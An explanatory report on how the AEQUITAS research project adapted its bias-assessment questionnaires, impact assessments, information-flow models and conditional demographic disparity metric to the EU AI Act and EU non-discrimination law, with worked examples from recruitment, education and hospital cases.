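# How the AEQUITAS project fitted fairness methods to the EU AI Act

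## The project and the legal requirements it worked towards

AEQUITAS was a European research project on fairness in artificial intelligence that ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025. It aimed to give developers ways to find unfair bias in AI systems, reduce it where possible, and design new systems with fairness in mind from the start. The European Union contributed 3,493,992 euros through Horizon Europe, its research funding programme, according to the University of Bologna's *AEQUITAS* page. The project started from the premise that nobody yet knew how to turn the principle of fairness into technical, social and legal requirements, or how to test whether a system met them, according to *Experimentation playground to assess and repair bias on AI* in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

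The University of Bologna coordinated the project, which included fifteen other organisations. Roberta Calegari led the university's team, which came from its departments of computer science, medicine, and political and social sciences. According to AEQUITAS's *Purpose and Scope*, the case studies came from the staffing company Adecco, the technology company Philips, Bologna's Sant'Orsola hospital and the University of La Laguna in Spain. Several partners took part to speak for people whom biased systems might harm. They included the Italian gay and lesbian association Arcigay, Women in AI, and Eurocadres, which represents professional and managerial staff.

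The Dutch organisation ALLAI was responsible for the ethical, legal and social side of fairness and for "building the bridge towards the technical community". The project also had a work package on legal and social awareness, which AEQUITAS's *WP6* describes as its "eyes and ears" on society. Members of the work package followed changes in law and policy so that the project's tools would reflect them. The same concern led to FairBridge, the project's questionnaire method for development teams.

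The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and AEQUITAS began while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it. The final text entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty-one months into the thirty-six-month project. AEQUITAS never fully updated its online documentation, which still describes the Act as "upcoming" and quotes draft provisions, some of which changed before adoption. A team using the project's methods now has to check them against the adopted Act and an amendment made after the project ended.

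### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The relevant duties apply to high-risk AI systems. *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains the two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is under product safety law and applies to toys, medical devices and other products that need a third-party check before sale. The second depends on the system's purpose. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, and names particular purposes within each.

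Recruitment and education both fall under Annex III of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance lists systems that decide admissions or assign people to institutions, and the Annex also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a person should receive. The Commission's recruitment example is a system that evaluates candidates and so affects which of them reach an employer. Such a system is high-risk and does not qualify for the Act's exceptions for tools with little influence on a decision.

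Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions are in Article 3, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that sells CV-screening software is a provider, the employer that buys it is a deployer, and an employer that builds its own tool is both.

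None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026 and moved their start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. Legislators delayed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that are to check compliance were behind schedule. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Non-discrimination law has no such transition period, so an employer whose software discriminates today is already liable under it.

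### The duties that bear on fairness

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them (allowing for foreseeable misuse), add any that emerge once the system is in use, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unfair treatment is one of these risks because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand. The Act names no fairness metric or threshold, so the provider has to choose both and justify the choice. The article also requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which applies to most software for schools.

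AEQUITAS's documentation quotes this article as requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, but the adopted wording is "in as far as technically feasible". A provider therefore has to show what design could technically achieve, and must address the remaining risks through control measures and information and training for deployers.

The Act addresses bias by name in Article 10, on data. Paragraph 2(f) (European Commission, *Article 10*) requires the provider to examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that Union law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) also requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found. The examination matters most where a system's outputs become its inputs, as when a hiring tool learns from the careers of people it shortlisted. The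 Act does not define "bias", as Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*, so Meding uses a 2021 Commission description of bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes.

The largest gap between the project's documentation and the law is in paragraph 3. The documentation quotes the draft requirement that data sets be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The adopted text requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and ...", all in view of the system's intended purpose. Read literally, the draft set a standard that no real data set could meet, because a single mistyped date of birth would breach it. The adopted version makes this a standard of effort, so a developer needs a record of the errors and gaps found, what was done about them, and why the data are still good enough for the intended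 use.

The softening has limits. "To the best extent possible" qualifies errors and completeness; it does not excuse data that leave out a group on whom the system will be used. Nor does clean data settle the question of bias, because an accurate record of ten years of discriminatory hiring is free of errors in the ordinary sense. (The Commission's own summary above the article also drops the qualifier, though a note there warns that the summaries are not binding.)

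Testing for bias often needs data on the characteristic in question, and data protection law restricts the use of the most sensitive kinds. Article 10(5) of the original Act dealt with this by letting providers of high-risk systems process such data exceptionally, to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and moved its content into a new Article 4a. The conditions remain strict:

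- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, under controls that the provider documents;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first;
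- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The new article also extends the permission, on the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators reasoned that deployers can introduce bias too, and that a scoring tool for public permits can exclude people from services. The extension does not require anyone to test for bias. In January 2026, when the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked that such processing still be allowed only where strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the adopted text includes that condition. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can look for bias in preparation for the duty that takes effect in December 2027.

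The first condition in Article 4a means trying synthetic data, which the AEQUITAS test environment was meant to generate, before using real sensitive data. The ban on access by other parties counts against uploading sensitive data to a shared platform and favours the stand-alone version that the project planned for use on an organisation's own premises. Article 4a covers only what data protection law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and parents' education are not special categories, so a team testing for gaps along those lines needs an ordinary legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, and does not need Article 4a.

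Under Article 14, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, providers must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes helping overseers resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, but not equal accuracy for every group, so a good average can hide poor results for a minority unless the provider checks for them under Articles 9 and 10. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

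The fundamental rights impact assessment is the only duty here that falls on deployers alone, and it applies to only some of them. AEQUITAS's documentation lists it as "(proposed)" and describes it as applying to high-risk systems in general. The adopted version, in the European Commission's *Article 27*, is much narrower. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that deploy Annex III systems (except those for critical infrastructure), and anyone who deploys a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For example, a state school must do the assessment before it first uses an admissions tool, but an ordinary private company that screens job applicants need not do one. The deployer describes how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements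 for human oversight, and what will happen if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority. Since the 2026 amendment, the deployer may refer to a data protection impact assessment where the two overlap.

### When a disparity is unlawful

Article 10 refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", so a developer has to look outside the AI Act to find out what is prohibited. EU equality law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Lawyers call this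 exception objective justification.

As Meding stresses, direct discrimination does not require intent. The project's documentation could mislead on this point because it explains unfairness partly through "disparate treatment", a term from American law that it defines as intentional. A European developer who relied on this definition would wrongly clear a model that discriminates directly but unintentionally.

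Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and software shortlists 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The employer has a good chance of justifying this disparity if it arises because the software filters for a lorry licence, which the job requires and fewer of the women hold. But the employer will struggle to justify the same disparity if the software causes it by marking down anyone who has worked part-time. The project's preferred measure, conditional demographic disparity, comes closer to the legal question because it compares only applicants who share a relevant characteristic, but somebody must still decide which characteristics are legitimate.

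*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) bases its thesis on this difference. It treats bias as a technical notion that the Act can regulate through technical duties, and discrimination as a legal judgement that stays with existing equality law. The division is sound, though limited, and it means that a completed bias examination is evidence in a discrimination case but does not decide it.

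Which grounds count depends on the field. Four directives do most of the work:

| Directive | Grounds | Fields | School education |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000/43/EC (race equality) | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, vocational training, social protection, education, goods and services | Covered |
| 2000/78/EC (employment equality) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training | Not covered |
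| 2006/54/EC (equal treatment at work) | Sex | Work, vocational training, occupational pensions | Not covered |
| 2004/113/EC (goods and services) | Sex | Goods and services | Expressly excluded |

Recruitment is therefore well covered. Education is covered fully only for racial and ethnic origin, and socio-economic status is not a protected ground in any of the four. This is awkward for AEQUITAS because its main test case concerns education and compares people by socio-economic status. A gap between socio-economic groups could still amount to indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantaged an ethnic minority, but someone would have to show the ethnic disadvantage itself. National law sometimes goes further. Spain, where three of the project's partners are based, passed a general equality law in 2022 that covers education and includes socio-economic situation as a protected ground.

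The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, has a longer list of protected grounds. Besides the grounds in the directives, Article 21 lists language, genetic features, political opinion, social origin, property and birth. Meding reads the list as closed, although the words "any ground such as" suggest examples. On either reading, social origin and property are close to socio-economic status but not identical to it. The Charter is also harder to use than a directive because it primarily binds public authorities, lawyers dispute how far it applies between private parties, and courts weigh the right to non-discrimination against other rights.

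Under the AI Act, though, the Charter may be enough to bring a bias within Article 10. Article 10(2)(f) lists three kinds of bias as alternatives, so providers must examine a bias likely to have "a negative impact on fundamental rights" whether or not any directive prohibits the result. If a school admissions system disadvantages poorer children, its provider would have good reason to treat the gap as a bias to examine and mitigate under Article 10, but could not call it indirect discrimination under the directives on that ground alone.

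## Turning legal provisions into questions and impact assessments

Article 10 leaves developers to decide which attributes to compare and which measure to use. AEQUITAS tried to help them with FairBridge, a method in which experts write a questionnaire and the development team works through it. Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues presented it at a systems science conference in 2025, in *AI-fairness*. They had first tried to get experts from several fields to agree on one methodology, but the literature was too large and the process too slow. So they fixed only the format and let the experts keep changing the content.

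### How FairBridge works

Legal experts go through the legislation article by article and rephrase each article's requirements as questions. Sociologists add questions based on surveys and focus groups with the people a system may affect. Technical experts then attach measurements to the questions, suggest changes and add questions of their own.

These experts do not work on any particular system. The "business users", who are responsible for an organisation's decisions about its system, answer the questions. The "technical users" are the organisation's developers and data scientists. They build the system and give the business users the figures they need, partly through scripts that run when a question appears or is answered. A script can draw a chart, fill in an obvious answer, or mark an answer as recommended or discouraged and explain why.

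The questions and answers form a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. Each question links to its possible answers, and each answer links to the next question, unless the questionnaire ends there. All teams start at the same question, but each sees only the questions its answers lead to. Experts update the method by editing the graph. For example, when legislators softened the requirement that data be "free of errors and complete", an expert would have had to rewrite only the questions based on that paragraph.

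Ciatto and colleagues illustrate this with a team that has data but no model yet:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Q1. What do you already have? | Data and algorithms; only data; neither |
| Q2. Where is the dataset? | A link or an upload |
| Q3. Which protected attributes does it contain? | A list that a script draws from the dataset, with the likely ones marked |
| Q4. Which notion of fairness do you want? | Calibration; independence; separation; causality |
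| Q5. Which metric? | Statistical parity; equalised odds; equal opportunity; Darlington criterion |
| Q6. Which disparities should be mitigated? | Entries that a script computes for the chosen attributes and metrics |

After Q6 the team would choose a mitigation algorithm and train a model. (Two of the metrics in Q5 fit this path badly. Equalised odds and equal opportunity compare a model's predictions with true outcomes, and a team without a model usually has no predictions.)

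The law should matter most at Q4, but there the team only gets a list of fairness notions to choose from. Independence means that every group receives favourable outcomes at the same rate, while separation compares groups only among people with the same true outcome. The driving-job software described earlier, which shortlisted men at twice the rate of women, violates independence. It could still satisfy separation if it treated qualified men and women alike and a smaller share of the women were qualified. A script can suggest metrics that fit the chosen notion, but none of the six questions covers the field of use, the grounds the law protects there, or a possible justification. Ciatto and colleagues call the example simplified and incomplete, so a fuller graph could include such questions, but someone would still have to write the rule that leads from the answers to a notion of fairness.

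Another of their examples is a yes-or-no question about whether the system will discriminate on racial grounds. A technical user could suggest the more likely answer by computing disparate impact, which compares groups' success rates. But this metric is not enough to support either answer, because an employer may be able to justify a poor ratio, and a good ratio does not rule out direct discrimination against an individual.

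Ciatto and colleagues do not claim that the questions guarantee legal compliance. They accept this limit because considering all the legislation at once would overwhelm even a large group of experts, whereas a group can start with single articles and add requirements later. This is a sensible way to begin, but it works least well where one provision depends on another. For example, questions written from Article 10 alone would leave out the equality directives it relies on.

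The project released the method as open-source software in October 2025. According to Women in AI's *AEQUITAS Experimenter* (2025), the software translates requirements such as those in the AI Act into technical steps, and runs metrics and mitigation methods based on users' answers. Answering all the questions on a path gives the team a useful record of its choices, but a regulator could still disagree with any of them.

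### Deciding whether to build the system

The questionnaire is most useful to a team that has already decided to use AI. TAIRA, the Trustworthy AI Readiness Assessment, comes before that decision, which AEQUITAS calls "question zero". It has seven steps:

1. State the problem.
2. Define the solution.
3. Identify the stakeholders and other relevant factors.
4. Assess the solution against the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019.
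5. Test the solution ethically.
6. Compare the options and choose the best.
7. Reflect on the process and document it.

AEQUITAS tried TAIRA in a workshop on its education case, a tool meant to forecast how pupils in the Canary Islands would later perform at school, so that schools could offer remedial teaching or enrichment early. The organisers filled in the first two steps, and technical, legal, ethical and policy experts did the rest. Participants questioned whether a more accurate model would be fairer, since a model can be accurate by reproducing past discrimination. They also worried about the use of children's socio-economic data. In the "publicity test", they expected parents and teachers to have concerns about bias. They concluded that the system would be ethically acceptable if it was transparent and free of bias, and if it gave parents and students feedback and a means of redress.

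No real system is free of bias, so this conclusion is hard to use as a decision rule. The workshop was also a weak test of question zero, because participants assessed a single AI solution that others had chosen. AEQUITAS acknowledges this and recommends using TAIRA to compare several options, including some without AI. Here, an option without AI would be to offer tutoring to every pupil below a set test score.

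A team must also check that the law allows the system. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, and the project's Prohibited Social Scoring Assessment turns this ban into questions. The team first establishes whether the system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It then checks whether this leads to detrimental treatment. The ban applies if that treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or if it is unjustified or disproportionate to people's behaviour.

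AEQUITAS applied this assessment to a proposed hospital tool for flagging children at risk of abuse or neglect. Participants found that the tool would classify children, probably on the basis of personal characteristics, but that both the data and the response would stay within the hospital. They also judged that further investigation by doctors would be proportionate to the gravity of child abuse. The tool therefore did not count as prohibited social scoring.

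That conclusion is probably right, but one of the arguments for it is wrong. Participants reasoned that unjustified treatment is a concern in the areas listed in Annexes I and III of the Act, such as education and employment, which the tool did not directly affect. But the ban is not limited to those areas. Participants also assumed that the tool would flag children accurately. If it wrongly flagged poor families more often than others, the response would be harder to justify.

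The team dropped prediction even though the social scoring assessment had found that the law permitted the system. AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview* says that this assessment and the experiments showed that fairness can mean refraining from prediction. The fuller case report gives an earlier reason. When the team considered question zero, it found that the hospital's data were statistically limited and ethically sensitive. This account is more convincing, because finding a system lawful is no reason to abandon it.

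An AEQUITAS team used language models to extract rules from clinical manuals, then turned the rules into a five-question checklist to help emergency doctors spot abuse or neglect. One question covers unexplained delay in seeking care, and another covers injuries that do not match the explanation given. Evaluators who applied the checklist by hand to 35 past cases identified all 17 confirmed cases of abuse or neglect and wrongly flagged two of the 18 controls. AEQUITAS reports an accuracy of about 89%, but these counts give 94%; 89% is the share of controls correctly cleared. The team also had an older language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer the questions from more than 21,000 admission records. AEQUITAS puts the false positives at around 5%, which would be about a thousand wrongly flagged cases if that is a share of all records. The team judged full automation unsuitable.

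### Linking design choices to fundamental rights

FRIA-F, the project's fundamental rights impact assessment, comes later, when there is a design to examine. Participants receive a set of "triggers", features of the system's design or use. They identify which Charter rights each trigger could harm and propose mitigation. For example, if a model learns from past test scores that partly reflect poverty, its predictions may repeat the disadvantage and affect the right to education.

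AEQUITAS held a second workshop to apply FRIA-F to the education tool. Participants linked several triggers to human dignity, because a school that used the tool without human oversight could treat students as data points. They saw a dilemma in using sensitive characteristics, which developers need to detect bias but could also misuse. They also noted that students and parents had no way to challenge a decision. Their proposals included human review, audits of the dataset and limits on collecting invasive personal data.

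Participants had too little information about how the tool processed data, what model it used or what it produced, so much of their discussion was speculation about what such a system might do. AEQUITAS concluded that FRIA-F suits the later stages of development, when these details exist. Participants also asked for time to prepare and for questions that covered how people would use the system as well as its technical features.

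This problem could be worse outside a research project. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out the assessment, but the provider makes most of the design choices behind FRIA-F's triggers. A school that buys a tool can assess those triggers only if the provider discloses enough information. FRIA-F therefore fits better into the provider's risk management under Article 9, with the provider passing the results on to deployers. Even a well-informed deployer could treat the triggers as boxes to tick, a temptation that ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) calls "inherently dangerous".

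### Following information through the Adecco recruitment process

The Information Flow Model (IFM), developed by researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, can supply some of the missing detail. It consists of "sites", which hold information, and "channels", which turn information from one or more sites into something new. A CV is a site, while a recruiter's decision to shortlist and a scoring algorithm are both channels. Because people and software appear in the same diagram, an analyst can follow a possible bias forwards to the people it affects, or trace a harm back to its source.

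For the education tool, the modellers interviewed a technical decision-maker at the provider and described how the developers filled in missing answers, selected variables and anonymised records. The FRIA-F participants lacked this kind of detail, so it would help to draw the model first and give it to the people assessing rights. The model also showed that the training data did not record which pupils had received extra help, so a pupil who recovered thanks to tutoring would look like one who had never needed it.

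The recruitment case shows the method in more detail. AEQUITAS identifies the company as Adecco. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025), in *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, describe what is evidently the same process without naming it. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer and mapped eight channels:

1. A recruiter turns the client's needs into a job description and a set of requirements, with help from an AI tool, and forms a personal idea of what the client wants.
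2. An AI matching tool ranks candidates in the company's database.
3. The recruiter looks for candidates on LinkedIn and elsewhere.
4. The recruiter also searches the database directly.
5. The recruiter selects candidates from all these lists.
6. The recruiter calls them and narrows the selection.
7. The recruiter interviews those who remain and draws up a final list.
8. The client chooses whom to hire.

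The modellers also mapped how the matching tool works. It extracts features from the CVs and the vacancy, then compares them once by meaning and once by fixed rules. It combines the two scores, adjusts the total for the candidate's distance from the employer, and passes the top candidates to the recruiter.

Brännström and colleagues then looked for paths by which information about a group could reach the final list. They found no open path for gender inside the matching tool, as long as its filter for gendered language works. Employment gaps, which can reveal parental leave, do not affect the matching because the tool does not record dates of employment. But the software's safeguards do not cover the recruiter's assumptions about what the client wants, which affect every later selection, or the client's final choice. AEQUITAS adds that recruiters often infer seniority from age.

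The distance modifier was the only open path found within the tool. It lowered the scores of candidates who lived further from the employer, and so favoured people in metropolitan and industrial areas. Distance is not a protected attribute, but where people live can correlate with ethnic origin or income. The modifier could therefore amount to indirect discrimination, but the model cannot be used to establish this without data on actual candidates.

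Recruiters also could not tell whether first and tenth place were far apart or almost level, because the tool showed them a ranked list without the two sub-scores. The designers had left the sub-scores out to avoid confusion. Recruiters also did not know that the tool ignored their own job description whenever the client had supplied one.

AEQUITAS recommended removing or redesigning the distance modifier, and suggested applying distance only where a vacancy demonstrably requires it, a condition close to the legal test of objective justification. The project also recommended showing recruiters the sub-scores, building gender equality guidelines into the selection process and logging recruiters' reasons.

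A path that the modellers call closed may not be closed in practice. They had no data to check whether the language filter worked, and they did not interview candidates. They also dismissed the risk to non-native speakers because the tool ignores the names of schools and employers, but it might still misread unusual wording. In a separate experiment on a language-model component that Adecco uses to screen CVs, AEQUITAS found that gendered vocabulary and unconventional wording affected matching scores.

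### The dispute over the word "bias"

AEQUITAS showed the Adecco analysis to a union representative and a human rights activist from Period Think Tank. Both saw value in the IFM but objected to its non-normative definition of bias. The IFM defines bias as a systematic deviation from what a decision process is described as doing, and it classes harm to people separately, as "impact".

Their objection has legal weight because Article 10 covers biases according to their likely effects, whatever the designers intended. Adecco's distance modifier worked as its designers intended, so on a strict reading it was not a bias, even though the modellers considered it the tool's main discrimination risk. Separating bias findings from impact findings does help analysts see which step contributes to which harm, and Brännström and colleagues accept that a system can cause harm while working as designed.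 But a team that copied only the "bias" findings into its Article 10 documentation could leave out the system's most serious problem, so it needs to include the impact findings too.

The researchers kept the definition when they used the IFM to assess an interview-scoring tool that a municipality was considering. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) models the provider's tool and the municipality's hiring process separately, then combines them. The tool scored each answer on its own, which limited the scope for bias, and the provider's tests found none by gender or ethnicity. In some cases, however, outside human assessors scored the whole interview instead, and recruiters could not see when this happened. Recruiters also could not edit the scores, which made it easier to accept the ranking than to question it.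 The provider's tests had not fully covered either problem. Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines. This evidence is encouraging but not independent, because Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid for the assessment.

### Is profiling prohibited?

In its IFM analysis of the education tool, AEQUITAS wrongly described profiling as "a practice prohibited under the AI Act". It suspected that the tool might be profiling pupils and recommended further investigation.

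The Act does not ban profiling in general. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, health or behaviour. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting the risk that someone will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, nor does it cover forecasting a child's school results.

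Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a purpose listed in Annex III from the high-risk category. To qualify, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, for example because it only carries out a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment by a person. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

A tool that predicts each pupil's results from test scores and family background almost certainly involves profiling. Using it to steer pupils towards remedial or advanced teaching probably falls under Annex III. If both are true, the provider cannot avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that the tool only advises teachers.

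The bans originally adopted in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, so a team that believed the project's statement might abandon a lawful system. The team actually has to prepare for the high-risk duties, including the bias examination.

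## Measuring disparities with the context that discrimination law considers

FairBridge, TAIRA and FRIA-F help a team decide which disparities to look for, but the team still has to measure them. For this, AEQUITAS contributed a version of conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which compares groups only among people who share a relevant characteristic. Calegari presented it in *AI Fairness Compliance* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025 and described it as legally valid. The measure is useful, but the case for its legal validity is weak.

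### How EU courts compare groups

The legal argument comes from *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), which reviews judgments of the EU Court of Justice and national courts. A claimant must first show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with how others in a similar situation are treated. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant, who can dispute the evidence or justify the rule. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, which statistics to accept and how large a disparity must be. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it a deliberate feature of the law.

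The Court has set no general threshold. It usually asks, in these or similar words, whether a rule affects "considerably more" women than men. It has found discrimination where 80% of the people affected were women, and an adviser to the Court thought 60% would probably be too few. A smaller disparity may be enough if it has lasted for years.

Wachter and colleagues also criticise courts for often looking only at the people who are disadvantaged. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees disadvantages all ten black employees. If the test is whether most of the disadvantaged employees are black, the company can pass by disadvantaging ten white employees as well. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a group's share of the bad outcomes with its share of the good ones. The Court has endorsed this approach but not applied it consistently.

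### Demographic disparity with and without context

Demographic disparity (DD) makes this comparison for the whole population:

DD = N − P

N is the group's percentage share of all unfavourable outcomes, and P is its share of all favourable outcomes. A positive DD means the group does worse than the others. In the driving-job example, women receive 80 of the 140 rejections (57.1%) and 20 of the 60 places on the shortlist (33.3%), so their DD is 23.8 points.

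CDD makes the same comparison separately for each value *r* of a contextual variable, then averages the results:

CDD = Σᵣ (nᵣ / n) × (Nᵣ − Pᵣ)

Here nᵣ is the number of people with value *r*, and n is the total number of people. Suppose 80 of the men and 40 of the women hold a lorry licence, and the software shortlists half of each group. Women then make up a third of the licence holders it shortlists and a third of those it rejects, so the gap among licence holders is zero. The formula fails for applicants without a licence because the software shortlists none of them, so women's share of those shortlisted can't be calculated.

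Wachter and colleagues illustrate CDD with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, the subject of a well-known 1975 study. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. In the published figures for six departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of those admitted, a DD of 14 points. But women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. With department as the context, women accounted for 40% of rejections and 42% of admissions, a slight advantage. This is good evidence that the departments did not favour men, but it leaves open whether the university should have offered more places in the subjects women chose.

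### Extending the measure to predicted scores

The formulas for DD and CDD require yes-or-no outcomes, but the AEQUITAS education tool predicts test scores. Calegari therefore rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, sets 400 evenly spaced thresholds, and calculates DD and CDD at each one. A pupil counts as having a favourable outcome if their predicted score reaches the threshold, and an unfavourable one otherwise.

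A threshold counts as fair if the disparity for every group is smaller than a chosen tolerance, which was 20 percentage points in the experiments. The final figure, FairRate, is the share of thresholds that count as fair. If 300 of 400 thresholds passed, FairRate would be 0.75.

This figure gives every threshold equal weight, including those that no school would use. The Canary Islands' education evaluation agency, which supplied the data, uses only three thresholds to sort pupils into four performance levels. A model could have a high fair share and still be unfair at the threshold that decides who gets help.

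### A worked example from the Canary Islands

The agency's data cover pupils in two primary grades and one secondary grade between 2015 and 2019. The dataset has 83,857 rows and 554 columns. Calegari reduced it to 17 features and trained a small neural network to predict maths scores. The protected attribute was an index of economic, social and cultural status, and Calegari split the pupils at its average into a better-off and a worse-off group.

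The paper works through one threshold, 0.45, with the mother's education as the context. Its counts for the test data are as follows:

| Mother's education | Better-off, favourable | Better-off, unfavourable | Worse-off, favourable | Worse-off, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3 | 0 | 434 | 491 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 843 | 732 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1,106 | 565 |
| 4 (highest) | 1,546 | 1,134 | 2,210 | 514 |
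| All | 1,551 | 1,137 | 4,593 | 2,302 |

After weighting, the better-off group has 38.9% of the unfavourable outcomes and 23.3% of the favourable ones, so its CDD is 15.6 points. With only two groups, the worse-off group's CDD is always the same size with the opposite sign.

Virtually all of this disparity comes from the highest education level. There, the better-off group received 1,134 of 1,648 unfavourable outcomes (68.8%) and 1,546 of 3,756 favourable ones (41.2%), a gap of 27.6 points. The gaps at the other three levels are close to zero because only eight of their 4,179 pupils are better-off, which leaves almost nobody to compare. The weighted average still includes these gaps as if they showed equality, which lowers it from 27.6 points to 15.6.

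The paper's figure for DD is wrong, at least on its own counts. It gives 4.2 points, but the table's bottom row gives:

1,137 / 3,439 − 1,551 / 6,144 = 33.06% − 25.24% = 7.8 points

Adding the context therefore doubles the disparity in this example, whereas the published figures suggest that it nearly quadruples it.

Calegari also does not explain why the better-off pupils fare worse. Among pupils whose mothers have the highest education level, 58% of the better-off reach the threshold, compared with 81% of the worse-off. This is surprising because the share of all pupils who reach it rises with the mother's education, from 47% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. Swapped group labels would not explain the result, since nearly all the worse-off pupils would then have highly educated mothers. Someone should check the data preparation before drawing conclusions about these pupils.

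A low prediction is not necessarily a disadvantage. A pupil with a low predicted score would get extra help if the school used the tool to allocate remedial teaching, but would miss out if the school used it to select pupils for enrichment.

Calegari deleted every row with a missing value in the selected columns, which may also have removed many of the pupils who matter most to a study of discrimination. According to AEQUITAS, around 20–40% of pupils in each year group had no family information, and the missing answers may be linked to low achievement or immigrant status. If the 9,583 pupils in the table are the whole test set, which was 30% of the cleaned data, about 32,000 pupils remained after the deletion. A provider would have to explain this loss when showing that its data were sufficiently representative under Article 10.

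### Results across all thresholds

Calegari also tested the method on a public dataset of 649 pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. Here the protected attribute was sex, and the model predicted final grades in Portuguese. The fair shares for both datasets were:

| Data and protected attribute | Context | Fair share without context (DD) | Fair share with context (CDD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese schools, sex | Weekly study time | 0.150 | 0.511 |
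| Portuguese schools, sex | Mother's education | 0.150 | 0 |
| Portuguese schools, sex | Father's education | 0.150 | 0 |
| Canary Islands, socio-economic status | Mother's education | 0.844 | 0.905 |
| Canary Islands, socio-economic status | Father's education | 0.844 | 0.926 |

The study-time result comes from the Portuguese data, so it is about boys and girls, not socio-economic status. The project's website wrongly presents it as a finding of the Canary Islands case. For the Canary Islands, the paper reports only the results for parents' education, where the improvement was much smaller.

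With 400 thresholds, these figures should be fractions with a denominator of 400, but they match denominators of 313 for the Portuguese data and 243 for the Canary data. The paper gives no reason for this. Calegari may have left out very high and very low thresholds, where every pupil falls on the same side and the formulas don't work.

Calegari concludes that sex has no significant effect on performance once study time is taken into account. That conclusion is too strong, because almost half the thresholds still fail. The fall to zero with parents' education is also hard to interpret. Boys and girls generally have similarly educated parents, so holding parents' education constant should change little. The zero could be due to small numbers, since the test set has only about 195 pupils, spread over as many as five education levels, and the paper gives no margins of error.

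### Who decides which context is legitimate?

The Portuguese results come from one model and one set of predictions, but depending on the context, the model is fair at none of the thresholds, at 15% of them or at 51%. A provider that wanted a good result could report only study time. Meding warns of this kind of "fairness hacking", in which developers choose whichever metric makes their system look fair. CDD gives developers more opportunities to do this because they can choose the context as well as the metric.

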